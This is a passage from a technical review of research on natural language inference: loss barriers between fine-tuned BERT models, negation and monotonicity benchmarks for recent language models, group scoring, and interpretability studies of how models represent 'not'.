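These mixtures lie on a straight line between the two models. At each point, the researchers measured the loss on MNLI, which training reduces. The loss is lower when a model gives the correct labels higher probabilities. A loss barrier is a rise in loss along this line. Its height is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the two models' losses. If both models have a loss of 0.4 and the worst mixture has a loss of 0.6, the barrier's height is 0.2.

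Juneja and colleagues first compared the five models that did best on invalid pairs with full word overlap and the five that did worst. Mixing two of the best or two of the worst produced no large barrier, but mixing one of each often did. They then grouped all 100 models by the barriers between them, using only MNLI data:

| | Larger group (88 models) | Smaller group (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean MNLI accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
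| Mean accuracy on invalid overlap pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |

The smaller group behaved as if word order hardly mattered, but the larger group's models tended to do worse on pairs that test the constituent shortcut. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller group treated sentences as unordered collections of words, while the larger group had learned something about grammatical structure and used it in a different shortcut.

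The published means and standard deviations imply that the split between groups accounts for only about 30% of the total variance in accuracy on invalid overlap pairs. Within the larger group, the standard deviation was still 11 points. The groups also differed by half a point on MNLI, with all 12 models in the smaller group below the larger group's average. MNLI accuracy was therefore related to which shortcut a model used, but the difference was too small for anyone to notice without the other results.

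Barriers do not always separate strategies either. The same analysis found no clear groups among RoBERTa models, which did much better on the overlap pairs. Even for BERT, the researchers could connect models with different strategies by a curved path along which the loss stayed almost constant.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, examined where in the network the difference arises. They took the ten models that did best on the overlap pairs and the ten that did worst, and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Joins in the first three quarters of the network hardly affected MNLI accuracy. Later joins lowered it considerably if the two parts came from different groups, but not if they came from the same group. The models therefore seem to process sentences similarly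 until the last few layers, where their strategies diverge.

### Newer and larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 100-run experiment on a recent large language model, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of it. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models with up to 32 billion parameters on just 128 SNLI or MNLI pairs, three times each. The runs on SNLI make the better comparison, because the largest models' SNLI scores were nearly identical from run to run:

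| Trained on SNLI | SNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 96.1 ± 0.1 | 58.8 ± 5.6 |
| OLMo2, 32 billion parameters | 98.0 ± 0.1 | 66.7 ± 2.7 |

HANS scores again varied much more than benchmark scores, though three runs are too few to show the full range. The HANS averages are also low, since always answering "entailment" would score 50%. The 100 BERT models averaged about 57%, but they had trained on nearly 393,000 pairs.

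Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on one unfamiliar test set correlated with accuracy on another, after controlling for accuracy on the training benchmark. They found no consistent pattern: accuracy on two test sets could rise and fall together while one model trained, but move in opposite directions while another did. A good HANS score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on a different challenge set.

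Some of BERT's difficulty with HANS may come from stopping training early. Each of the 100 models made three passes through the MNLI training data, the usual number. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that training for more than ten passes significantly improves BERT's results on HANS.

The largest recent experiment of this kind varied pretraining and used an artificial task instead of NLI. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about distances and other geometric relations between cities. The models differed only in their initial weights and the order of their data, and their final losses were all within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all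 elsewhere. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

Repeating only the fine-tuning changed the results much less, except for models near the middle of the range. In the BERT experiment, by contrast, randomness in fine-tuning alone produced a wide spread. The 100 BERT models all started from one pretrained model, so the experiment couldn't measure how much varying the pretraining would have added to that spread.

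Yang and Park also tested whether the models' internal vectors caused the difference. They trained two weak models to match the vectors of a strong one, then fine-tuned them, and both reached almost 30% on the mixed examples. Training them to match the strong model's outputs instead left them at about 7%. In Pythia, a family of ordinary language models, matching vectors raised a weak model's accuracy on unfamiliar two-step problems from 25.6% to 40.3%.

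## Large language models on NLI benchmarks and negation tests

Developers of large language models have mostly stopped reporting NLI scores. *Lost in Inference* found one exception among the major releases up to 2024, GPT-3, whose developers gave a score for part of ANLI. The paper argues that the benchmarks are still useful because they separate stronger models from weaker ones. Results on negation tests are more mixed, with some frontier models getting perfect scores on one test and doing badly on another. Some of the low scores reflect how the questions are worded.

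### Five benchmarks and six models

*Lost in Inference* tested three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models. All six were base models, without instruction tuning. The benchmarks were SNLI, MNLI, HANS, the third round of ANLI, and αNLI, in which the model chooses the better of two explanations for a pair of events.

With no worked examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on every benchmark except αNLI. A single example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at about ten examples. The best models then reached 80% to 90% on some benchmarks, but none passed 70% on ANLI. Larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same family, except on αNLI, where the largest Llama did no better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which scored about 85%. The researchers checked whether the models had seen test items during training and found almost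 no effect on the scores.

Forty of the largest Llama's errors on MNLI were read to see how much room for improvement was left, and every one involved some ambiguity. In one pair, the premise says that you could annex Cuba but "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. MNLI labels the pair a contradiction, but Llama chose neutral, as did 31 of 100 people who judged it.

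Those 100 judgements come from ChaosNLI, a dataset of new labels for about 1,500 pairs from each of SNLI, MNLI and αNLI. The new majority label differs from the original for 32% of the MNLI pairs and 25% of the SNLI pairs. Measured against the new MNLI labels, accuracy rises from 64.0% to 69.7% for the largest Llama and from 57.7% to 67.5% for the 70-billion-parameter model, but drops from 54.0% to 51.5% for one of the Mistral models.

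When people disagree, a model can also be judged by how well its probabilities match the split. The researchers measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the distribution of human labels, *Q* is the model's distribution and *M* is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. On the Cuba pair, a model that was certain of "neutral" would score 0.48, and one that was evenly split between neutral and contradiction would score 0.03.

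Larger models matched people better, and the match improved during training. All six models were closer to the human distribution than chance, but much further from it than two groups of people are from each other. Developers can measure this gap even on benchmarks where accuracy has little room to rise.

The results are good evidence that NLI benchmarks work as a general measure of progress, but they show little about how models handle negation or monotonicity. Even the 40 errors are weak evidence on this. At 80% to 90% accuracy, a model makes 1,000 to 2,000 errors on MNLI's development set. Non-upward monotonicity pairs make up less than 1% of MNLI, or fewer than 100 pairs in that set. If Llama got half of them wrong, a sample of 40 errors would contain only one or two on average and could easily contain none.

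### GPT-3 and InstructGPT on negated pairs

In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested earlier language models on 200 negated pairs from MoNLI and on the pairs that Hossain and colleagues made by adding "not" to benchmark sentences. The last column shows the score for always giving the most common label.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT, told that the task involves negation | Commonest label |
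|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated SNLI pairs | 26.7 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 56.5 |
| Negated MNLI pairs | 35.9 | 54.8 | 62.5 | 39.3 |
| Negated RTE pairs | 52.5 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 78.9 |
| MoNLI | 54.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |

Instruction tuning raised the scores on the first three sets, although the RTE result is barely better than always answering "non-entailment". The tuning did not help on MoNLI, the only one of the four sets built to test monotonicity. Truong and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT used the fact that a dog is an animal but applied it in the wrong direction under "not". The prompt mattered too, since InstructGPT scored 69% on similar pairs in tests by She and colleagues. In a small check, ChatGPT did well on difficult examples, so Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for newer models.

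### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026) tested 29 models on short inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". For example, "Savir must be at the party" implies that Savir is probably there, but "Savir might be at the party" does not. The benchmark has ten valid inference patterns and three invalid ones, with varied names, activities and question wording, for a total of 14,320 prompts. The models had to answer yes or no directly, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible.

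Some questions are plain, such as "Is it correct that ...?", and others are negated, which reverses the expected answer. The researchers wrote the same negation both with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that ...?", "Is it invalid to conclude that ...?") and with "not" ("Is it not correct that ...?"). Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". The drop was much larger for some of the strongest models, from 78.5% to 17.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 78.1% to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Four small models did slightly better with "not".

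The pattern of answers suggests that these drops reflect something other than a failure to understand negation. Eleven of the 15 question templates involve valid inferences. That proportion, together with each model's accuracy and its share of "yes" answers, determines how often the model said yes to valid and to invalid inferences. Each cell below gives the percentage of "yes" answers for valid inferences, then for invalid ones.

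| "Yes" answers (%), valid / invalid | Plain question | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected answers | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89 / 13 | 4 / 28 | 81 / 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 / 35 | 13 / 54 | 96 / 54 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67 / 11 | 23 / 26 | 69 / 28 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters (open) | 98 / 2 | 0 / 68 | 63 / 38 |
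| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters (open) | 100 / 97 | 82 / 83 | 86 / 95 |

Opus answered the "not" questions much as it answered the plain ones, mostly saying yes when the inference was valid and no when it was not. This is probably because English speakers often use "Is it not correct that ...?" to ask for agreement, like "Isn't it correct that ...?". Hasan and colleagues note this ambiguity. The two Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini seem to have read the question that way, so their low scores don't show that they reasoned badly about the inference. The smallest Qwen3 model is different, because it said yes to nearly everything.

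The benchmark's expected answers also treat some neutral pairs as contradictions. If Savir might be at the party, it does not follow that he probably will be, but that isn't ruled out either, so the pair is neutral. Yet the benchmark expects "yes" to "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" Gemma 4 made almost no errors when asked whether a conclusion was valid or invalid to draw, which is a question about what follows. When asked whether the conclusion was incorrect, it said yes to only about 36% of the invalid inferences, and many of its "no" answers were defensible.

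Both problems affect the benchmark's main measure, the competence floor. This is the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose expected answer is "yes" and the other on questions whose expected answer is "no". A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and random guessing scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5, with Gemma 4 highest at 0.675 and Opus 4.7 at 0.570. On plain questions, Gemma 4 was right on about 98% of both valid and invalid inferences, and Opus 4.7 was right on 89% of valid inferences and 87% of invalid ones.

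The weak models' failures are harder to explain away, since only ten models score above 0.5 even on plain questions. These failures can also differ between models with similar overall accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.6% overall, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 56.9%. On plain questions, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 95% of the valid inferences but rejected only 35% of the invalid ones, while Qwen3 accepted 47% and rejected 99%.

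### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues took questions from six existing benchmarks, avoiding yes-or-no questions, and paired each with up to four negated versions, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", and any city other than Madrid is a correct answer.

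They built 126,756 pairs and used GPT-5.6 Luna to remove those in which the negated question was ungrammatical, ambiguous or no longer the negation of the original, which left 105,048. Most of the rejected questions used "never", which can add a meaning about time. They then tested eight models and recorded how often each model's answer changed when the question was negated, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly in the original form.

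Six open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters changed their answers in 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. In the rest, they repeated the original answer, such as "Madrid". The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their answers in 48.0% and 60.3% of cases. When a model changed its answer, it nearly always gave something of the right kind, such as another city.

Models were more likely to repeat their original answer when the question was negated if they were more confident of that answer. They also tended to give the same answer to different negated questions of a given type. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of some country is more likely to be wrong when the country is France.

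These questions are odd, and a person might assume that "not" was a typing error. The people who checked the dataset judged whether the questions were well formed but did not answer them, so there is no human score for comparison. Still, repeating "Madrid" is wrong for the question as written, and most of the models made this kind of error in about half of the cases or more.

Claude Sonnet 5 did far better when the prompt spelled out how to treat negation. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, wrote logic puzzles from rules such as "e is true if f is not true" and "f is true if e is not true". These two rules have two consistent solutions, one in which e is true and one in which f is. Whether e counts as true therefore depends on the convention in force:

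- A credulous reading accepts e because it is true in at least one solution.
- A skeptical reading rejects it because it is not true in all of them.
- A well-founded reading leaves it undefined.

The researchers also used a fourth convention, in which a program tries to prove each statement and treats it as false if the attempt fails. On this example, the program would run forever.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly on 120 such puzzles, under all four conventions. OpenAI's older o4-mini averaged 94.8%. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the convention, and merely reordering the rules often changed their answers. These open models were also older than the two top models, so the gap does not show how far behind the best open models of 2026 are.

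Sonnet 5 can follow a stated rule for "not" through a long puzzle, so its errors on the capital-city questions probably come from how it responds to an unusual question rather than from a general inability to process negation. The tests differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

### Few monotonicity tests of recent models

Neither the capital-city questions nor the logic puzzles test whether a model can infer "I do not have brown sugar" from "I do not have sugar". Researchers have had suitable tests for years. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) reports that collections of diagnostic problems have consistently included monotonicity for decades, and Choi was still using the 2019 dataset MED in July 2026. But few monotonicity results for language models were published in 2025 and 2026, and apparently none for the newest frontier models. Tan and Blanco found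 that three language models did no better than guessing on MoNLI, but they tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters.

The closest test of a more recent large model is in Japanese. In *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*, Mikami and Yanaka (2026) built FoNLI, a dataset of 5,737 NLI pairs covering particles that mean roughly "also", "even" and "only". Some pairs replace a term with a broader or narrower one. For example, "Even freshmen are attending" does not entail "Even freshmen in the faculty of literature are attending".

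GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 85.1%. Mikami and Yanaka give no separate score for the monotonicity pairs, so this figure can't show how well GPT-5.2 handles them. It does hide a large weakness in handling presupposition, as GPT-5.2 scored 41.5% on 1,057 pairs that depend on it. For instance, "Taro might have come too" takes for granted that someone else came but leaves open whether Taro did.

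FoNLI also includes sentences in which a negation cue does not have its usual meaning. The particle *shika* requires a negated verb, so *Taro-shika ko-nakatta* contains "did not come" but means "Only Taro came". Replacing *shika* with *wa* gives *Taro-wa ko-nakatta*, "Taro did not come", which contradicts the first sentence. The larger models generally labelled such pairs correctly, while smaller ones often failed.

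Mikami and Yanaka made several versions of each problem by changing the nouns and verbs while keeping the label, then measured how often a model gave two versions the same answer. If a model answers "yes" to four of five versions and "no" to the fifth, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, and its score is 0.6. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.927. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 0.916 even though its accuracy was only 52.2%, because it answered "yes" to most problems. As with a low DCE in the causal test, agreement between versions shows only that a model is consistent.

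### Scoring an item together with its variants

A stricter method combines consistency with correctness by giving credit only if a model is right on an item and all its variants. Suppose a model gets 95% of single items right, and each item belongs to a group of four variants. If its errors are independent, it gets a whole group right with probability

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

A model that scores 95% on single items would score about 81% on groups of four variants if its errors were independent. The group score would fall to 80%, the lowest possible, if no two errors fell in the same group, and would stay at 95% if the model always failed either all four variants or none. The drop from single items to groups therefore reflects how scattered a model's errors are.

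When a model is asked the same questions several times, its errors tend to cluster on particular questions. *EarthRecord* (2026), a study of AI agents that answer questions about satellite images, gave each model three tries at 226 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 88.8% of all tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have been right all three times on about 158 questions and wrong all three times on fewer than one. Instead, it was right all three times on 193 and wrong all three times on 20. Errors may cluster less when a question is reworded than when it is repeated unchanged.

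Group scoring is especially good at exposing shortcuts if the variants have different correct labels. Take the four pairs made from "sugar" and "brown sugar", in both directions, with and without "do not":

| Rule | Single pairs right | Groups of four right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore "not" | 50% | 0% |
| Always answer non-entailment | 50% | 0% |
| Use the word relation, but answer non-entailment after "not" | 75% | 0% |
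| Flip a coin | 50% | 6% |
| Correct rule | 100% | 100% |

The third rule scores fairly well on single pairs but never gets a whole group right. Similarly, a model that ignores negation gets 67% of single pairs right on ScoNe-NLI but no complete set of six.

With group scoring, one bad variant can spoil a whole group. If every group in the probability benchmark included a "not correct" or "not valid" question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could get at most about 17.5% of the groups right, largely because it interpreted those questions differently from the researchers. Group scores also fall as groups get larger, even for a model that makes only occasional random errors. Scores are therefore comparable only when the groups are the same size and people have checked the label of every variant.

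## How two language models process negation internally

A model's answers can show that it mishandles "not", but not how it gets from reading the word to choosing an answer. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) proposed a rule that language models might follow when an NLI problem contains negation. They then looked for its steps in the internal vectors of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct.

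### A rule for matching events

In their version of NLI, the premise is one or three short sentences called assumptions, and the hypothesis is a single sentence called the claim. Each sentence describes an event with a subject, a verb and an object. Its polarity is +1 if it affirms the event and −1 if it negates it. The proposed rule has two steps:

1. Check whether any assumption describes the same event as the claim, ignoring polarity. If none does, answer "unknown".
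2. If one does, compare the two polarities. Answer "true" if they agree and "false" if they differ.

"True", "false" and "unknown" correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. To write the rule as a formula, let *p*ᵢ be the polarity of assumption *i* and *p*_c the polarity of the claim. Let *m*ᵢ be 1 if the two events match and 0 if they don't. The relative polarity is *ρ*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ × *p*_c, which is +1 when the polarities agree and −1 when they differ. The rule computes

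*r* = Σ *m*ᵢ × *ρ*ᵢ

and answers "true" if *r* = 1, "false" if *r* = −1 and "unknown" if *r* = 0. It assumes that at most one assumption matches the claim.

If the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim is "John visited PlaceA", the events match, so *m* = 1. The polarities are −1 and +1, so their product *ρ* is −1. Then *r* = *m* × *ρ* = −1, and the answer is "false". If the claim also contains "did not", *ρ* becomes (−1) × (−1) = 1 and the answer is "true". If the claim is "John visited PlaceB", *m* = 0 and the answer is "unknown", whatever the polarities.

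The rule resembles the shortcut of predicting contradiction when only one of two similar sentences is negated. But it applies only when the events are identical, in which case it is logically correct.

Doan and colleagues do not model monotonicity. Their rule treats "I do not have sugar" and "I do not have brown sugar" as different events and labels the pair "unknown", although the first sentence entails the second. The rule also fails on "No one visited PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA", which contradict each other but have different subjects. So evidence that a model follows this rule doesn't show whether the model can reverse the relation between two words under "not".

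### Three of seven models pass the behavioural tests

Doan and colleagues first tested seven open models of similar size on 42,000 prompts each. One test used matching events in all four combinations of polarity. A second used events that differed from the claim in one or more elements. A third gave the model one matching assumption and two irrelevant ones (distractors).

| Accuracy (%) | Matching events | Mismatched events | One match, two distractors |
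|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3 | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1 | 57.4 | 91.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9 | 51.7 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

Three models scored above 85% on every test, and the other four scored below 60% on mismatched events. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 answered "true" to nearly everything. Granite did slightly better than Phi-4 Mini on matching events but 47 points worse on mismatched ones, so a test limited to matching events would not have revealed Granite's main weakness.

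Doan and colleagues had enough computing power to study only two of the three successful models in detail. On problems with one relevant assumption and two distractors, Qwen3-8B scored 98.94% and Phi-4 Mini scored 89.37%. The researchers then added or removed "not" in one assumption at a time and measured the change in the model's preference for "true" over "false". Changing the relevant assumption had 37 times as much effect as changing a distractor for Qwen3-8B, and about 15 times as much for Phi-4 Mini.

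The distractors shared no subject, verb or object with the claim, which made them easy to ignore. The second test was stricter, because some of its assumptions differed from the claim only in the subject or only in the object.

### How Distributed Alignment Search works

A model could pass these tests without computing anything like *m* or *ρ*. To look for those variables, Doan and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues had applied to a BERT model fine-tuned on MoNLI. An ordinary interchange intervention swaps a whole vector or a fixed block of its components. DAS swaps a subspace, meaning the part of the vector that lies along certain directions, and uses training to find those directions. For claim polarity, the steps are:

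1. Choose a layer and a position in the text, such as the last word of the claim.
2. Carry out an interchange intervention from a source prompt to a base prompt, but replace only the part of the base vector that lies in the subspace.
3. Work out what the rule predicts for the base prompt if its claim had the source's polarity.
4. Adjust the subspace to make that answer more likely, and repeat with many pairs of prompts. The model itself never changes.
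5. Fix the subspace and test it on events that the search has not used.

If *h*_b and *h*_s are the base and source vectors and the columns of *B* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the new vector is

*h′* = *h*_b + *BB*ᵀ(*h*_s − *h*_b).

For example, suppose each vector has two components, and the model stores a variable as the sum of the two components. The base vector is (1, 3) and the source vector is (5, −3), so the sums are 4 and 2. Swapping the source's value into the base along the direction (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 2), which has the source's sum, 2, but keeps the base's difference between components, −2. Swapping either component alone would not produce the source's sum, which is why DAS can find variables that a search through individual components misses.

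Doan and colleagues used 64-dimensional subspaces and searched every second layer at two positions, the end of the claim and the point where the model gives its answer. They used 700 events for training, 150 to choose among the results and 150 for the final test. The final score is the share of swaps that produce the answer the rule predicts.

### Controls against copying the answer

Suppose the base prompt's answer is "true" and the source's is "false". If a swap changes the base answer to "false", the subspace might hold the claim's polarity, but it might simply hold the source's answer. Doan and colleagues therefore included pairs for which these two explanations predict different results. The table gives examples for claim polarity, with the assumption before the slash and the claim after it:

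| Base prompt | Source prompt | Source's own answer | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| John visited PlaceA / John visited PlaceA | John did not visit PlaceA / John did not visit PlaceA | True | False |
| John visited PlaceA / John visited PlaceA | John did not visit PlaceA / John visited PlaceA | False | True |
| John visited PlaceB / John visited PlaceA | John visited PlaceA / John visited PlaceA | True | Unknown |

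In the first row, the swap should make the base prompt's claim negative but leave its assumption affirmative, so the answer should change to "false". If the subspace copied the source's answer instead, the answer would stay "true". For event matching, some swaps moved a match from a source whose answer was "false" into a base prompt where the rule then predicted "true".

For each variable, the researchers reported the subspace's lowest score across the controls, because a good average could obscure a failure on one control. The table shows the best layer for each variable and position.

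| Lowest score across controls (%) | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, answer | Phi-4 Mini, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim polarity | 88.1 | 77.0 | 13.3 | 52.4 |
| Assumption polarity | 70.2 | 68.3 | 15.3 | 41.7 |
| Relative polarity | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Event matching | 90.7 | 88.4 | 62.9 | 68.9 |

At the end of the claim, the two separate polarities were fairly easy to identify, though about 30% of swaps failed on the hardest control for assumption polarity. At the answer position, both were much harder to identify, while identification of relative polarity remained near 100%. This is consistent with the model first representing each polarity and later keeping mainly the result of comparing them.

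Doan and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these subspaces by replacing their contents with values from randomly chosen prompts. Doing this at the end of the claim lowered accuracy by 36 to 60 points more than doing it to random subspaces of the same size.

### Relative polarity or the final decision?

The near-perfect scores for relative polarity are the hardest to interpret because, when two events match, the answer is always "true" if relative polarity is +1 and "false" if it is −1. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that swaps between matching prompts therefore can't show whether the subspace holds a comparison of polarities or the model's decision between "true" and "false".

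The test of other wordings has the same problem. The subspace learned from "did not" worked in at least 98% of swaps with "never", "failed to" and three other forms. We would expect this if the subspace held the decision, because the decision doesn't depend on how the sentence expresses negation.

Prompts with no match can help separate relative polarity from the answer, because their answer is always "unknown" while their polarities still agree or differ. Doan and colleagues moved the relative-polarity subspace from these prompts into prompts with a match. This usually changed the answer, whatever the source's relative polarity. When the source had the opposite relative polarity, the answer reversed as predicted more than 99% of the time. When the source had the same relative polarity, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases.

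The way the subspace was trained may explain this. Whenever the search moved relative polarity from a source without a match into a matching base prompt, the rule predicted a reversal, so nothing in training penalized a subspace that always caused one. Suppose the learned part of a vector pushes the answer towards "true" by 12 units and the rest pushes it towards "false" by 7, for a net push of 5 towards "true". If a neutral part from the source replaces the learned part, the net push becomes 7 towards "false". Doan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the pattern they found.

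They also tested whether matching and relative polarity work together. They started with base prompts that had no match, then swapped in a match from one source and a relative polarity from another source that also had no match. With both swaps, Qwen3-8B gave the predicted answer 98.5% of the time when it was "true" and 92.3% when it was "false". For Phi-4 Mini, the rates were 92.3% and 62.8%. Either swap alone produced the predicted answer at most 12.5% of the time. The two subspaces interact, but this doesn't show that the models literally multiply *m* by *ρ*, because it is unclear what the relative-polarity subspace represents when it comes from a prompt without a match.

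### Why a successful swap does not identify a unique variable

Even a perfect score can be consistent with more than one account of what a subspace contains. In the MoNLI-trained BERT, the subspace that appeared to encode the relation between two words instead encoded the identities of the two words. Geiger and colleagues also trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects, and its subspace for "the first two objects are equal" could not be split into object identities. Swaps succeeded almost perfectly in both networks, so distinguishing the two designs required a further test.

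A swap can also create an effect that the model does not normally produce, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose the base vector is (0, 0) and the source vector is (2, 0). Only the second component affects later layers, and it is 0 in both vectors, so copying the whole source vector has no effect. But swapping along (1, 1)/√2 gives (1, 1), whose second component changes the answer. The search has combined a difference that does not affect the answer with a direction that is normally inactive.

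Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a real language model. They also found a subspace that did seem to hold the intended information. They argued that the problem is less likely in the main vectors passed from layer to layer, the kind Doan and colleagues used.

A swap combines parts of two vectors into one that the model might never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common methods, including a version of DAS, produce such unusual vectors. These vectors are harmless if later layers ignore what makes them unusual, but misleading if they activate a pathway that ordinary inputs don't use.

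Copying the whole vector is a useful comparison because it involves no training. On one benchmark, DAS typically changed the output two to three times as much as copying the whole vector did. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect, as in the example with 12 and −7.

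Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess by training DAS to match the effect of copying the whole vector, instead of rewarding ever larger effects. They recommend reporting the two effects side by side. Doan and colleagues' comparison with random subspaces is an easier test to pass, since a random subspace usually has little effect on the answer.

Limiting the search to directions in the vector is an important safeguard. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that a search that may use arbitrarily complex transformations can match almost any network to any algorithm. They also reached a perfect score on language models with random weights. DAS avoids this extreme, but several algorithms may still fit the same network. Doan and colleagues therefore claim only that they found subspaces that affect the answer as their rule predicts, not that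 these are the model's own variables.

### Partial transfer to MNLI

The researchers trained the subspaces on artificial prompts, so they also tested the same subspaces on MNLI. Following Hossain and colleagues, they used sets containing an MNLI pair and its three negated versions. They chose 155 sets whose labels follow the rule, with "true" when neither or both sentences contain the added "not" and "false" when only one does. In another 101 sets, all four pairs are labeled "unknown".

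| MNLI result (%) | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single pairs labelled correctly | 80.2 | 54.8 |
| Complete sets of four labelled correctly | 54.8 | 18.1 |
| Swap of the same relative polarity gives the predicted answer | 81.6 | 60.4 |
| Swap of the opposite relative polarity gives the predicted answer | 83.2 | 65.3 |
| Removing a match changes the answer to "unknown" | 77.9 | 88.9 |
| Adding a match changes "unknown" to "true" or "false" | 63.9 | 65.7 |

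These swaps took place at the answer position. Swapping in the opposite relative polarity at the end of the claim instead gave the predicted answer in only 25.9% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 36.9% for Phi-4 Mini. The subspaces therefore transfer only partly, even to pairs selected to fit the rule.

Adding a match worked less well than removing one, and Doan and colleagues suggest that recognizing matching events may be the main difficulty in natural text. MNLI's premises and hypotheses usually describe an event in different words. A model could compare the polarities correctly and still output "unknown" because it failed to match the two descriptions.

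### Constructing "not gas" and suppressing "gas"

Doan and colleagues looked for variables that affect the answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, traced how information about "not" moves through a model. They used unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", for which "dog" is a correct continuation and "frog" is not. They considered two possible mechanisms:

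- **Construction.** The model forms a representation of the whole negated phrase, which then favours suitable answers. "Not gas" might favour "solid".
- **Suppression.** The model starts with all the likely answers and lowers the scores of those that fit the negated word.

Their most detailed analysis covered Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. In the early layers, they carry information about "not" to the word it negates. By the fourth layer of Llama, a probe could detect almost perfectly from that word's vector whether "not" was present. Middle layers then carry information about the negated phrase to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. Blocking attention at that position around Llama's layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy on negated sentences.

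The researchers converted these layers' outputs into scores for words to see what the layers were contributing. For "not in Asia", the output favoured "America", which supports construction. When the negated word was "Europe", the output lowered the scores of words such as "Europeans", which supports suppression. The researchers used another language model to check whether the ten most favoured words at each of nine layers were related to the negated phrase. For more than 80% of the examples, at least one word was. The same procedure found suppressed words related to the original concept for more than 30% of the examples.

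Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction. The percentages alone are weak support for that ranking. One related word among 90 was enough to count, and the percentages measure how often a mechanism was visible rather than how much it affected the answer. But the evidence for both mechanisms peaked at layer 14, where blocking attention also did the most damage.

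Yoon and colleagues emphasise suppression more when explaining how models handle questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". In Gemma 3 12B, negation weakened the retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthened a preferred alternative such as "Paris". The two accounts may differ because the tasks do. "Not a gas" suggests solids and liquids, but "not the capital of Spain" doesn't suggest any particular city.

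Both studies trace the effect of "not" to particular components. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) likewise found that a small set of attention heads affected how a much older model responded to negation, although disabling them moved the study's measure in opposite directions on two datasets.

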